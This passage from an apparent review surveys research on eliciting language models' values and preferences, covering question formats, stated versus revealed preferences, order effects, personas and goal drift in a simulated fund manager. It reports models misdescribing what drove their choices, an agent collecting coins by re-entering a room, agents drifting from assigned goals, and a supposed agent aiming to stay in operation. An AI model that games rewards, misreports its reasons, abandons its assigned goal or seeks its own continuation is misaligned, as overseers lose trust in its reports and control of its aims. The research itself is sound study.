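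They then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for open-ended answers, such as a blog post. The prompt still told the model to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its own text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. On the economic statements, most of these reversals moved the models to the right, so the format changed the overall profile as well as individual answers.

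No statement changed from disagreement to agreement, so the models probably didn't have 19 or 23 separate changes of opinion. They may have tended to agree when they saw a list of options, or to disagree when they wrote an essay. Either tendency would distort a profile, and the comparison can't show which format was closer to the truth. Both models are also long obsolete.

In *STONIC*, a far larger and more recent comparison, Chetvergov and colleagues gave 35 configurations of openly available models 5,144 situations that call for a decision. The models rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and answered freely without seeing options. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight comparisons in the pairwise test. When the model answered freely, it wrote about legal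 options, safety and regaining control.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a ranking of Schwartz's ten values. For the 17 configurations with complete data, the typical correlation between the rankings from ratings and from choices was 0.73. The rankings from free answers matched less well, at 0.43 with ratings and 0.50 with choices. Part of this gap may come from scoring errors. Ratings and choices concern the same ready-made texts, so any error in scoring those texts affects both rankings equally, whereas each free answer is a new text with its own scoring errors. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore claim only that the evidence does not support merging the results into one profile, and not that the models' values differ between formats.

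Their most striking result doesn't rely on value scoring. They offered each model its own earlier free answer alongside the ready-made responses. On a scale from −1 (always picks the ready-made response) to 1 (always picks its own), the 17 configurations with enough valid data scored between 0.51 and 0.93, with a median of 0.79. If models nearly always prefer what they would have written anyway, the lists they usually choose from leave out their favourite option. However, a model may also favour its own style. Most of the situations came with only two ready-made responses, and a model answering freely can look for a compromise between them.

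A list can also leave out the option of having no preference. *Mind the Gap: How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models* (2026), which shares only its main title with the study of invented pastimes, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they preferred. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned all of these into preferences, and may have produced GPT-5.1's firm views on tutoring.

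However, neutral answers are not necessarily more honest. In 95% of the invalid answers that Röttger and colleagues examined, the model stressed that it could not hold or express an opinion, yet 22% of those answers went on to argue for only one side. A model that has learned to disclaim opinions will do so whenever the format allows it. Forcing it to choose may then reveal a leaning that its open answers understate.

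Other comparisons disagree about how much the format matters. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports notable differences between models' ratings and their open answers to the same scenarios. These differences vary with the model and the language. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, reviews earlier work with conflicting results. One study found that models' cultural leanings became stronger without fixed options, while another found answers fairly consistent across formats.

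Noise could explain why leanings sometimes look weaker on a fixed list. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), questionnaires placed base models (those without post-training) near the political centre, while three other methods found a very mild lean to the left. The study suggests that base models often answered the questionnaires incoherently, and such answers average out to the middle of the scale, where they look like moderation.

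### Choosing a format, or using both

Open questions work well for finding goals that nobody has predicted, especially rare ones. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent ever sets itself the goal of staying in operation shouldn't begin with a list that includes that goal, because the list would suggest it to the agent. Open questions also work well for studying one agent closely, when the researcher has time to read every answer and has no other agents for comparison.

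Fixed lists are better for measuring a known difference, such as whether a new version of a model has become more averse to harm, or for repeating a question often enough to estimate small effects. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the Political Compass Test on these grounds. It accepts that the test misses the richness of open answers, but says the test gives a consistent and manageable basis for large-scale comparison. The conclusion must then be as narrow as the question asked, such as "the model picks the less harmful of two tasks".

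Researchers can make open answers comparable without preparing a list in advance. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) borrow a method from anthropology in which people list everything they can think of in some domain. They asked nine models for ranked lists many times, then used software to group similar entries. Each group's salience is its average score over all the lists. A group scores 1 on a list if it is at the top, less the lower it ranks (one fifth if it is last of five), and 0 if it is missing.

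Using the resulting groups, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the nine models had written the answers in 88% of cases, against 11% by chance, even though each model was playing one of five invented personas. Many of the prompts asked for things such as jokes and advice, so this doesn't establish that the models' goals are equally distinctive. A group must contain at least five similar entries, so the invented example's two goals about keeping itself running would not have qualified unless the agent had mentioned them again in later lists. Wigler and Tsfasman also count how many entries merely repeat the question's vocabulary, which is a useful check on any open answer about goals.

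Researchers usually combine the formats by starting with open answers and building the list from them. In the invented example, the researcher would code the 20 goals, write several items for each of the four categories in wording close to the agent's own, and then run pairwise choices. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) similarly asked models about their interests, then made those interests the theme of one of four rooms the models could explore. The list should also include "no preference" and "something else". If an agent often picks "something else", the researcher needs to go back to open questions.

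Survey researchers also put the closed question to everyone first, then ask a random subset of respondents to explain their answers in their own words. Because the subset is random, researchers can learn about the whole sample from its explanations, and coders read only a fraction of the material. With agents, such follow-ups could have shown whether "helping" sometimes meant staying in operation, if the agent's explanation matched its reason for choosing.

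*STONIC*'s comparison offers one more check, which is to add the agent's own earlier answer to the options. If the agent picks it nearly every time, even after it has been reworded to match the style of the others, the list is probably missing something the agent cares about. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each new model, because a list built from the answers of GPT-5, which wrote up projects when left alone, might have no item for Claude Opus 4.1's questions about its own nature.

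## Do agents act on the goals they state?

Ratings, forced choices and essays are all answers to questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether a model acts on what it says. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which a person reports, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from the person's choices.

To compare a language model's stated goals with its choices, researchers first have it state a principle or give a ranking. They then write situations in which that principle or ranking predicts a particular choice, without mentioning the principle or ranking, and measure how often the model makes that choice. Each question needs its own conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it.

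### From a principle to a case

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) pairs 23 general questions, each about a choice between principles, with 124 short scenarios. One question asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits someone else. GPT-4.1 called the sacrifice acceptable. It swerved when that meant hitting one person, but not when it meant hitting two.

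The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. They asked each general question in 11 wordings. The absolute deviation is the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle across the wordings and how often it followed that principle across the scenarios. For example, a model that endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) but follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios (50%) has a deviation of 0.32. The maximum is 1, for a model that always endorses a principle but never follows it, or the reverse.

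Claude dropped out of the comparison because it answered about 84% of the general questions neutrally, although it did take sides in the scenarios.

| Domain | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocity (returning good or bad treatment) | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Other (including choosing a partner and the environment) | 0.32 | 0.63 |
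| All questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

GPT-4.1 shifted most on reciprocity and Gemini on the mixed group. Each domain contains only four to six general questions, so different questions could easily change the order.

Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ P(scenarios) × log₁₀(P(scenarios) ÷ P(stated))

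The sum runs over the two principles, and the example above scores 0.11. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 and Gemini 0.42, which the researchers take as a sign that context changes GPT's underlying principles more deeply. The measure can't support that conclusion, because it only reweights the percentages used in the absolute deviation. With the researchers' small correction to avoid dividing by zero, a fall from 100% to 50% scores 1.20, but a rise from 50% to 100% scores 0.30. GPT's average may be higher partly because it answered the general questions more uniformly.

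A more serious problem is that the general answers often don't commit the model to anything in the scenarios. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five, but not two, has a clear limit. This study would still record a deviation, and its size would depend on how many scenarios lay beyond that limit. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The scenario then tells the model that it is Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model could believe, without contradiction, that most people prefer looks and that Peter doesn't.

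The same scenario does include a misleading explanation. GPT chose the more attractive partner when playing Peter, but the richer one when playing Kate, who had the same income and looks as Peter. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed. But because GPT was playing a character, the choice may show only what it expects women to want, not its own preferences.

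*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that choices like these aren't truly revealed preferences, because the model faces no consequences. The study required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose.

### Four rooms and a supply of coins

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung also had agents act on their choices. They first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each. Opus 4 usually mentioned consciousness or understanding when asked what it would most like to discuss, but wrote about "liminal spaces" and sea life when invited to talk about anything. Its stated preference therefore already depended on the question.

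The researchers then wrote 20 letters about each model's favourite topics and put them in one of four rooms. The other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. After a tour, the agent moved around freely and replied to the letters it opened. Each model had ten sessions without coins. In another ten, it had a budget of 200 coins, and entering the favourite room cost 20 while entering the criticism room cost 2. In another ten, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20.

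| Share of letters read that were about the model's favourite topics | No coins | Costs | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

An agent with no preference among the topics would read about 25% of its letters in each room. Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. Tagliabue and Dung describe "reliable correlations" between stated preferences and behaviour. They report shares like these but no correlation coefficients, and the results support the claim for only two of the three models.

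Rewards changed the models' behaviour more than costs did. Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 letters of criticism per session and 2.5 about its favourite topics, while Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 and 2.3. Opus 4 still read slightly more about its favourites (3.6 against 3.3). In one session, Opus 4 stopped visiting rooms and wrote that it needed to resist the temptation to accumulate coins. In another, it kept walking in and out of the criticism room to collect coins.

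These prices are a weaker test than they seem, because agents gave up little by paying them. The coins bought nothing except entry, and one payment of 20 gave the agent access to all 20 letters in its favourite room. Opus 4 had at least 128 coins left in every cost session where the researchers recorded its final balance. Agents could also collect rewards without reading anything, so they did not always have to choose between coins and letters.

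Some gaps between what agents said and what they did had more ordinary causes. Sonnet 4 sometimes said it would visit another room, then kept reading where it was. It also got stuck in loops, perhaps because the prompt included only its last 100 actions and it lost track of how many letters there were. Counting these episodes as evidence about its preferences would confuse motivation with competence.

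Tagliabue and Dung also gave these models and Hermes 3, an open model, a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. They added an irrelevant instruction or text to the prompt but kept the questionnaire's statements the same. Total scores could range from 42 to 294, with higher scores meaning greater wellbeing.

| Addition to the prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
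|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Answer inside a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| End each sentence with a maths symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Put a flower emoji after every word | 199 | 175 | – | 183 |
| Judge an unrelated dialogue first | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Assume a dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

Most of these changes are too large to be noise, since repeated runs of the same prompt usually varied by less than 10 points. The answers within each version were still mostly coherent, even though a fresh copy of the model answered each item. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire does not measure one stable state of wellbeing.

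Hedging may explain part of the pattern. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every item would score 168, close to three of the four scores recorded without any addition. It would also pass the researchers' coherence test. If a second job makes models hedge less, their scores could rise without any change in how they view themselves.

### The reason a model gives

A model can also be wrong about why it chose something. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, safety, durability and ease of continued use. Neither option was better on all four.

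The researchers fitted a statistical model to each language model's choices on 400 problems per theme. The statistical model gives each attribute a weight and multiplies it by the difference between the options on that attribute. For example, if efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, then efficacy contributes 2 and safety contributes 3. Safety is the main driver of this choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

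On 100 new problems per theme, the statistical model predicted 80.4% of the choices made by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with and without extended reasoning. But the attribute that the language model named matched the one inferred to drive its choices only 61.0% of the time. The match rate was about the same (61.3%) when the same language model instead scored each attribute in a separate conversation.

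The 61% figure makes the models' explanations look worse than they are. When the statistical model predicts the wrong option, its driver is an attribute that favours the option the language model rejected, so it can hardly match the language model's explanation. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate for those choices would be about 76%. Disagreement was also more common in close calls. When Freedman and Toni looked for the driver of the choice the language model actually made, disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest and 11% where one was far ahead.

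The remaining disagreements seem to be real. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the inferred driver, the researchers removed each in turn. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. The model's choices were therefore better evidence of what mattered than its explanations were. The inferred driver is still an incomplete account of a model's reasons, since removing it left the choice unchanged in about two-fifths of these cases.

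### Wrong beliefs or different preferences

An agent may act against its stated preference because it is mistaken about the facts. Suppose an agent says that missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and that passing the case to a doctor is half as bad as a false alarm. It answers "not ill" for a patient whose true chance of being ill is 30%. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for "not ill", 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "ill", and 0.5 for passing the case to a doctor, so the agent chose the worst option by its own stated preference.

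| Believed chance of illness | Cost of missing an illness | Expected cost: "ill" | Expected cost: "not ill" | Cost of passing it on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Pass it on |
| 10% | 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | "Not ill" |
| 30% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | "Not ill" |

The agent would have passed the case on if it had estimated the risk correctly and acted on the preference it stated. Its answer alone doesn't show whether it underestimated the risk or cares less about missed illnesses than it said. A more accurate estimate would correct the decision only if underestimating the risk was the problem.

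Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked models for the probability of illness in one conversation and for a decision in another. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever and infants' crying. The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions, given the probabilities it had reported. They assumed that a model is more likely to pick an option the lower its expected cost:

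P(option) = e^(−expected cost of the option) ÷ sum of e^(−expected cost) over all options

They also asked each model directly how it weighed the errors, and checked how many of its decisions each set of error weights predicted.

| Decisions predicted | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
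| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers appear to have fitted them to the same decisions they were used to predict. In some settings, models also passed on nearly every case, which is easy to explain with a very low cost for passing. But the reported costs still predicted decisions poorly. When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, the costs it reported matched fewer of its decisions than picking one of the three options at random, which would match a third. Models typically overstated how much more weight they gave to missed illnesses than to false alarms.

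The prompt's wording may explain some of this. It asked whether the model could make a decision, and Yamin and colleagues counted "no" as passing the case on. A model could treat that as a question about its confidence and answer without weighing any costs.

The method also depends on the probabilities, which are themselves self-reports. Adding random errors of about 10% to them changed the main cost estimates by no more than 2.5%. But random errors partly cancel out, so this check is less informative about a model that consistently overstates the risk. Asking for the probabilities in a different way gave similar results for most models, though less so for Llama.

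One result suggests that a model's beliefs and preferences aren't fully separate. When the researchers put a model's own probability estimate into the decision prompt, it passed on fewer cases and its implied costs changed substantially. The estimate added no information about the patient, so a model that had fixed costs and already used the estimate should have made the same decisions as before. Its decisions also became more predictable, with inferred costs now predicting 85% to 100% of them. The models can apparently weigh costs against probabilities, but they do so more consistently when the prompt states the probability.

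### What a gap can mean

When an agent's actions don't match its stated goals, the simplest explanation is that the statement is false. The best evidence for this is Freedman and Toni's removal test and the models' poor reports of their own costs. In both, the choices were regular enough to predict, but the model's account of them was less accurate. The model isn't necessarily lying, since it may have no way of observing what drives its choices.

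Alternatively, the choice task may measure something other than the stated preference. This explanation is the most plausible one for agents that collected coins without reading letters, and for many of the deviations Gu and colleagues found, where the scenario and the general question were about different things. *Mind the Gap*, a study of elicitation protocols, adds evidence that a study's design can create or remove a gap between stated preferences and choices. When models could give neutral answers to the general questions, their remaining stated preferences matched their forced choices in scenarios much better. When they could also give neutral answers in the scenarios, many nearly always did, and the correlation between stated preferences and scenario choices fell to around zero or below.

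Models may also have no single preference to find. The wellbeing scores support this most directly, because a flower emoji or a dislike of cats should not affect anyone's purpose in life. The change in implied costs after a model saw its own estimate also supports it. The strongest counterevidence is that Freedman and Toni could predict four-fifths of new choices, which would be impossible if models chose at random. Together, these results suggest that models have fairly regular preferences within one kind of task, but that these preferences often don't carry over to another.

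Researchers could separate these explanations better by repeating both measurements with small, irrelevant changes. If the statements and the choices each stay the same but disagree with each other, and the principle does apply to the scenario, the statements are probably false. If either varies with these changes, its average is a poor measure of the model's goals.

### When words and choices agree

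Tagliabue and Dung argue that when several independent measures agree, the best explanation is that they all measure the same thing. But the two measures here are not independent, because the same training shaped both, as it did the ratings and choices that Nahum and colleagues compared. If training portrays the Assistant character as curious about consciousness, the model will name that topic when asked and open letters about it when it can. Similarly, an actor playing a miser will complain about prices and refuse to tip, but this doesn't show that the actor is stingy. Agreement between the measures shows that the character is consistent, which helps to predict its behaviour, but not that the model reported a motive it found by introspection.

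*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models' self-reports contain anything specific to them. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Models seem to describe a typical assistant, and are often right because they are typical assistants. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, all 20 models had similar preferences among the tasks they had to perform, which fits this account.

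A better test is therefore whether a model's stated preference predicts its choices better than another model's stated preference does. Tagliabue and Dung's rooms would suit this test. Sonnet 3.7 named AI and creativity more often than consciousness, so the researchers could let both models choose between the letters they wrote for Opus 4 and those they wrote for Sonnet 3.7. If each model chose the letters written for it, a general taste for thoughtful conversation could not explain both results.

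## How much of a profile depends on the way the question is put?

Researchers can compare two models' stated preferences only if each model's answers stay the same when the question is asked slightly differently, and often they don't. A flower emoji was enough to change one model's wellbeing score, and Mythos 5.1's ratings changed with the interviewer's attitude. Some of this variation is random and averages out over many repeats, but the rest is systematic, so repeating the question doesn't remove it.

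### Asking the same question again

A model's temperature setting controls how random its output is, and at 0 the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guess five times which emoji belonged with each tweet, at a temperature of 0.2. For more than half of the tweets, the five guesses were not all the same, although both models were highly consistent on maths problems. The result shows only that a low temperature does not guarantee stable answers on matters of judgement, because guessing an emoji does not express a preference.

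Repeating the trials reduces this kind of noise at a predictable rate. If a model picks task A in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 40% to 89%, which is compatible with a mild preference for B. At 70 of 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%.

Setting the temperature to 0 discards information about how strongly a model favours an answer, though it may take less work. A model that gives answer A a probability of 51% will then choose A nearly every time, and so will a model that gives it 99%.

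### Which option comes first

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. Researchers ask it to choose between tasks A and B in 20 trials, 10 with A first and 10 with B first. It picks A in all 10 trials where A comes first and in none of the others. Overall, it picks A 50% of the time, the same rate we would expect from an indifferent model choosing at random.

| Invented model | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second | Average |
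|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Prefers A, ignores position | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Prefers A, also drawn to the first option | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% |

If researchers repeat the question in only one order, the first model appears to strongly prefer task A. Counterbalancing, which means using each order equally often, removes that error, but averaging the two orders then makes the model appear indifferent. Random ordering has much the same effect, and if the researchers don't record the order used in each trial, they can't recover it later. They have to compare the two middle columns to detect the problem. A utility model fitted to the averages gives the first two models the same scores as each other, and does the same for the last two.

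If the first option is always called "A", even this comparison can't distinguish a model that favours the letter from one that favours the first position. Researchers can separate the two effects by swapping the letters independently of the order, which takes four arrangements per pair.

Averaging is defensible if the model has no preference. Such a model still has to break the tie when the format forces a choice, and it may do so by picking the first option, so 50% is the right answer. Improving one option slightly would test whether the model is indifferent. An indifferent model should switch to the improved option wherever it is listed, while a model that ignores the content will keep picking the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be a good candidate for this test because it chose the first-listed potion in all 50 runs of the alchemy game.

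A model's answers can also depend on how a rating scale is presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They ran the scale from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and asked for answers as numbers or in words. Every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose human answers were used for comparison. A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, so it would hardly matter for a single answer, but it can change which country a model seems to resemble.

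### Ratings, forced choices and a neutral option

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences that models reveal while doing a job. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in opposing cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then judged the letters under different conditions.

| What changed | Smallest and largest effect across the six dimensions | Dimensions with a clear effect (p < 0.01) |
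|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.03 to 0.17 | 3 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.03 to 0.09 | 4 |
| Role: hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.06 to 0.37 | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or not | 0.02 to 0.77 | 3 |

The effects in the second and third rows were calculated with a different formula from the others, so the rows can be compared only roughly. Still, asking for reasons could matter far more than changing the number of points on the scale. Khan and colleagues consider all four changes irrelevant to the content of the question. That is convincing for the scale but less so for the roles, since an employer and a career coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

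Khan and colleagues' most consequential test concerns the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and its answers produced a ranking of countries, as in the original study. When they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

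Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely creates such preferences. Another reading is that GPT-4o has a weak leaning that shows only when it has to break a tie. The ranking did reappear under a somewhat different method, which pure noise would not explain. But a leaning that only breaks ties is much less alarming than a willingness to trade ten lives for one, and a forced-choice test cannot distinguish the two. The new experiment doesn't settle the exchange rates either, because it averaged ratings instead of fitting curves to different numbers of lives.

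A small follow-up to Anthropic's first task-preference test compared free text with forced choice. It gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs drawn from 12 tasks. Ten came from the Claude Opus 4 system card, five that Opus 4 had most preferred and five it had least preferred. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models answered either in free text, where they could refuse to choose, or in structured output (a fixed, machine-readable form), where they had to name an option. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into ratings, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

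Each task's rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats, so a task that rated above doing nothing in one condition did so in all of them, though the sizes of the ratings often differed substantially. Agreement in sign was easy to achieve because the list contrasted appealing tasks, such as designing a water filter, with unappealing ones, such as creating a pandemic virus. Tasks of middling appeal would have been more likely to change sign.

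Part of the instability in size comes from how the utility model calculates ratings. The gap between two tasks' ratings is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the model picks the first task over the second. If a model picks one task 90% of the time, the gap is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. A format that makes answers more decisive can therefore double the gap without changing what the model prefers. In free text, both models also often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, which left few comparisons for ranking those tasks and made their ratings very uncertain.

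The same experiment also offered sequences of two tasks. If preferences added up, the rating of a sequence would equal the sum of the ratings of its tasks. Sequence ratings were clearly but imperfectly correlated with these sums. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks, yet above sequences of those same tasks. A person might react the same way to extra work, but a researcher who had tested only single tasks could not have predicted this result.

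### Questionnaires and invented people

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models answer one of Schwartz's questionnaires as a single person would. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 values, answered on a six-point scale. In people, the values form a circle. Someone who cares about independence also tends to care about novelty, which is next to it, and less about conformity, which is opposite.

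The researchers gave six models the whole questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four added an instruction to answer as someone with a particular name, a set of demographic details, a short invented biography, or one important value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". They call this last prompt value anchoring. They mapped how the 19 values correlated in each model's answers, laid the map over the human one, and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a score of 0 would be a perfect match.

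| Distance from the human map (temperature 0.7) | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Biography | One important value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

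When the prompt named one value, the models also gave high scores to its neighbours on the circle and low scores to its opposites, even though the prompt didn't mention them. Their answers evidently reflect how human values relate to one another. With the basic prompt, the models gave either nearly identical answers in every run or inconsistent answers to items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot be treated as an individual with a coherent set of priorities.

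The map is weak evidence for that conclusion because it depends on differences between runs. A model with one firm and sensible set of values would give the same answers 300 times, which would leave almost nothing to correlate, so it could score badly because it was consistent. The contradictory answers within a questionnaire are better evidence. GPT-4's ranking of the values under the basic prompt is also better evidence. It bore little relation to the usual human ranking, while many other combinations of model and prompt produced rankings that correlated with the human one at above 0.8.

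Changing the questionnaire can also produce a different profile. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that among Schwartz's ten broad values, models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and to reject power and achievement. Zhang and colleagues measured the same ten values with questions from the World Values Survey, and stimulation, the wish for novelty and excitement, ranked first in 9 of 12 leading commercial models. The contrast could come from the survey's questions, which were not designed to measure Schwartz's values, or from differences between the models tested.

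### The same choice in different words

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, used the dictator game from experimental economics. Player A offers player B a share of some money. If B accepts, they divide it that way. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A offers nothing. The researchers described the game in three ways. The model either advised player A, played against the user in the first person, or read about players A and B and then took the role of A.

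| Estimated average offer, without asking for reasons | As an adviser | First person | In the role of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 hardly changed from one prompt to another, but a researcher could describe Llama 4 Scout as ruthless or generous depending on which prompt they used. Changing the amount of money made no meaningful difference to any model.

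A simple model of fairness helps to explain such large jumps. Cook and colleagues write the value of offering a share p as

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is what player A keeps. The weight α measures dislike of keeping more than half, and β measures dislike of giving away more than half. For offers below 50%, raising p by one point costs player A one point of money but reduces the unfairness penalty by 2α points. The best offer is therefore half if α is above ½ and nothing if it is below. Near that threshold, a small change in α can move the offer from 0% to 50%, so a large change in behaviour may reflect only a small change in preference. But when rewording the question changes the offer this much, an estimate of α from one wording is unsafe to apply to another.

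The researchers then disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader decides what discount to offer an institutional buyer and receives the full price if the buyer refuses. The best selfish choice is still to offer nothing. Most models moved towards it, and both Llama 4 models chose it. Cook and colleagues treat the two versions as the same problem, and the payoffs are the same. But few people feel obliged to give a bank half of their money, so a model that shares with a person and not with an institution may have one consistent preference that the equation leaves out.

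Personas had less influence than the description of the game. Cook and colleagues had seven models play 60 invented people. The persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any other model's. Most models kept offering roughly half whatever the persona, but their explanations were in the character's voice. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, for example, its explanation for a 45% offer was professional balance.

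### Context and elapsed steps

Most influences on an agent arise while it works, rather than from the question it is asked. Zhang and colleagues tested how the surrounding situation affects 106 models, using 625 scenarios that varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Pressure from norms significantly shifted eight of Schwartz's ten values, and hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most easily, while universalism and benevolence barely changed. Reasoning before answering made models 10% to 14% less responsive to most of these pressures but 13% more responsive to risk. Some parts of a profile may therefore be much more reliable than others, which a single reliability score would not show.

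In longer tasks, an agent can also move away from the goal it started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this goal drift. They gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to pressure towards a competing one. The agent managed a fund's shares over a series of simulated quarters, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. News articles and emails from stakeholders argued for the other goal but never ordered the agent to change. To measure drift, Arike and colleagues compared each run with an undisturbed one:

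drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Negative results count as zero. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent fails to sell shares that no longer suit its goal.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", drift nearly disappeared. The wording mattered most for the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which drifted by more than 0.9 under the plain prompt to maximise profit, much further than the two smaller models. An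 agent might behave this way without losing track of its goal if it reads "your goal is to maximise profit" as part of a wider job in which stakeholders' concerns also count.

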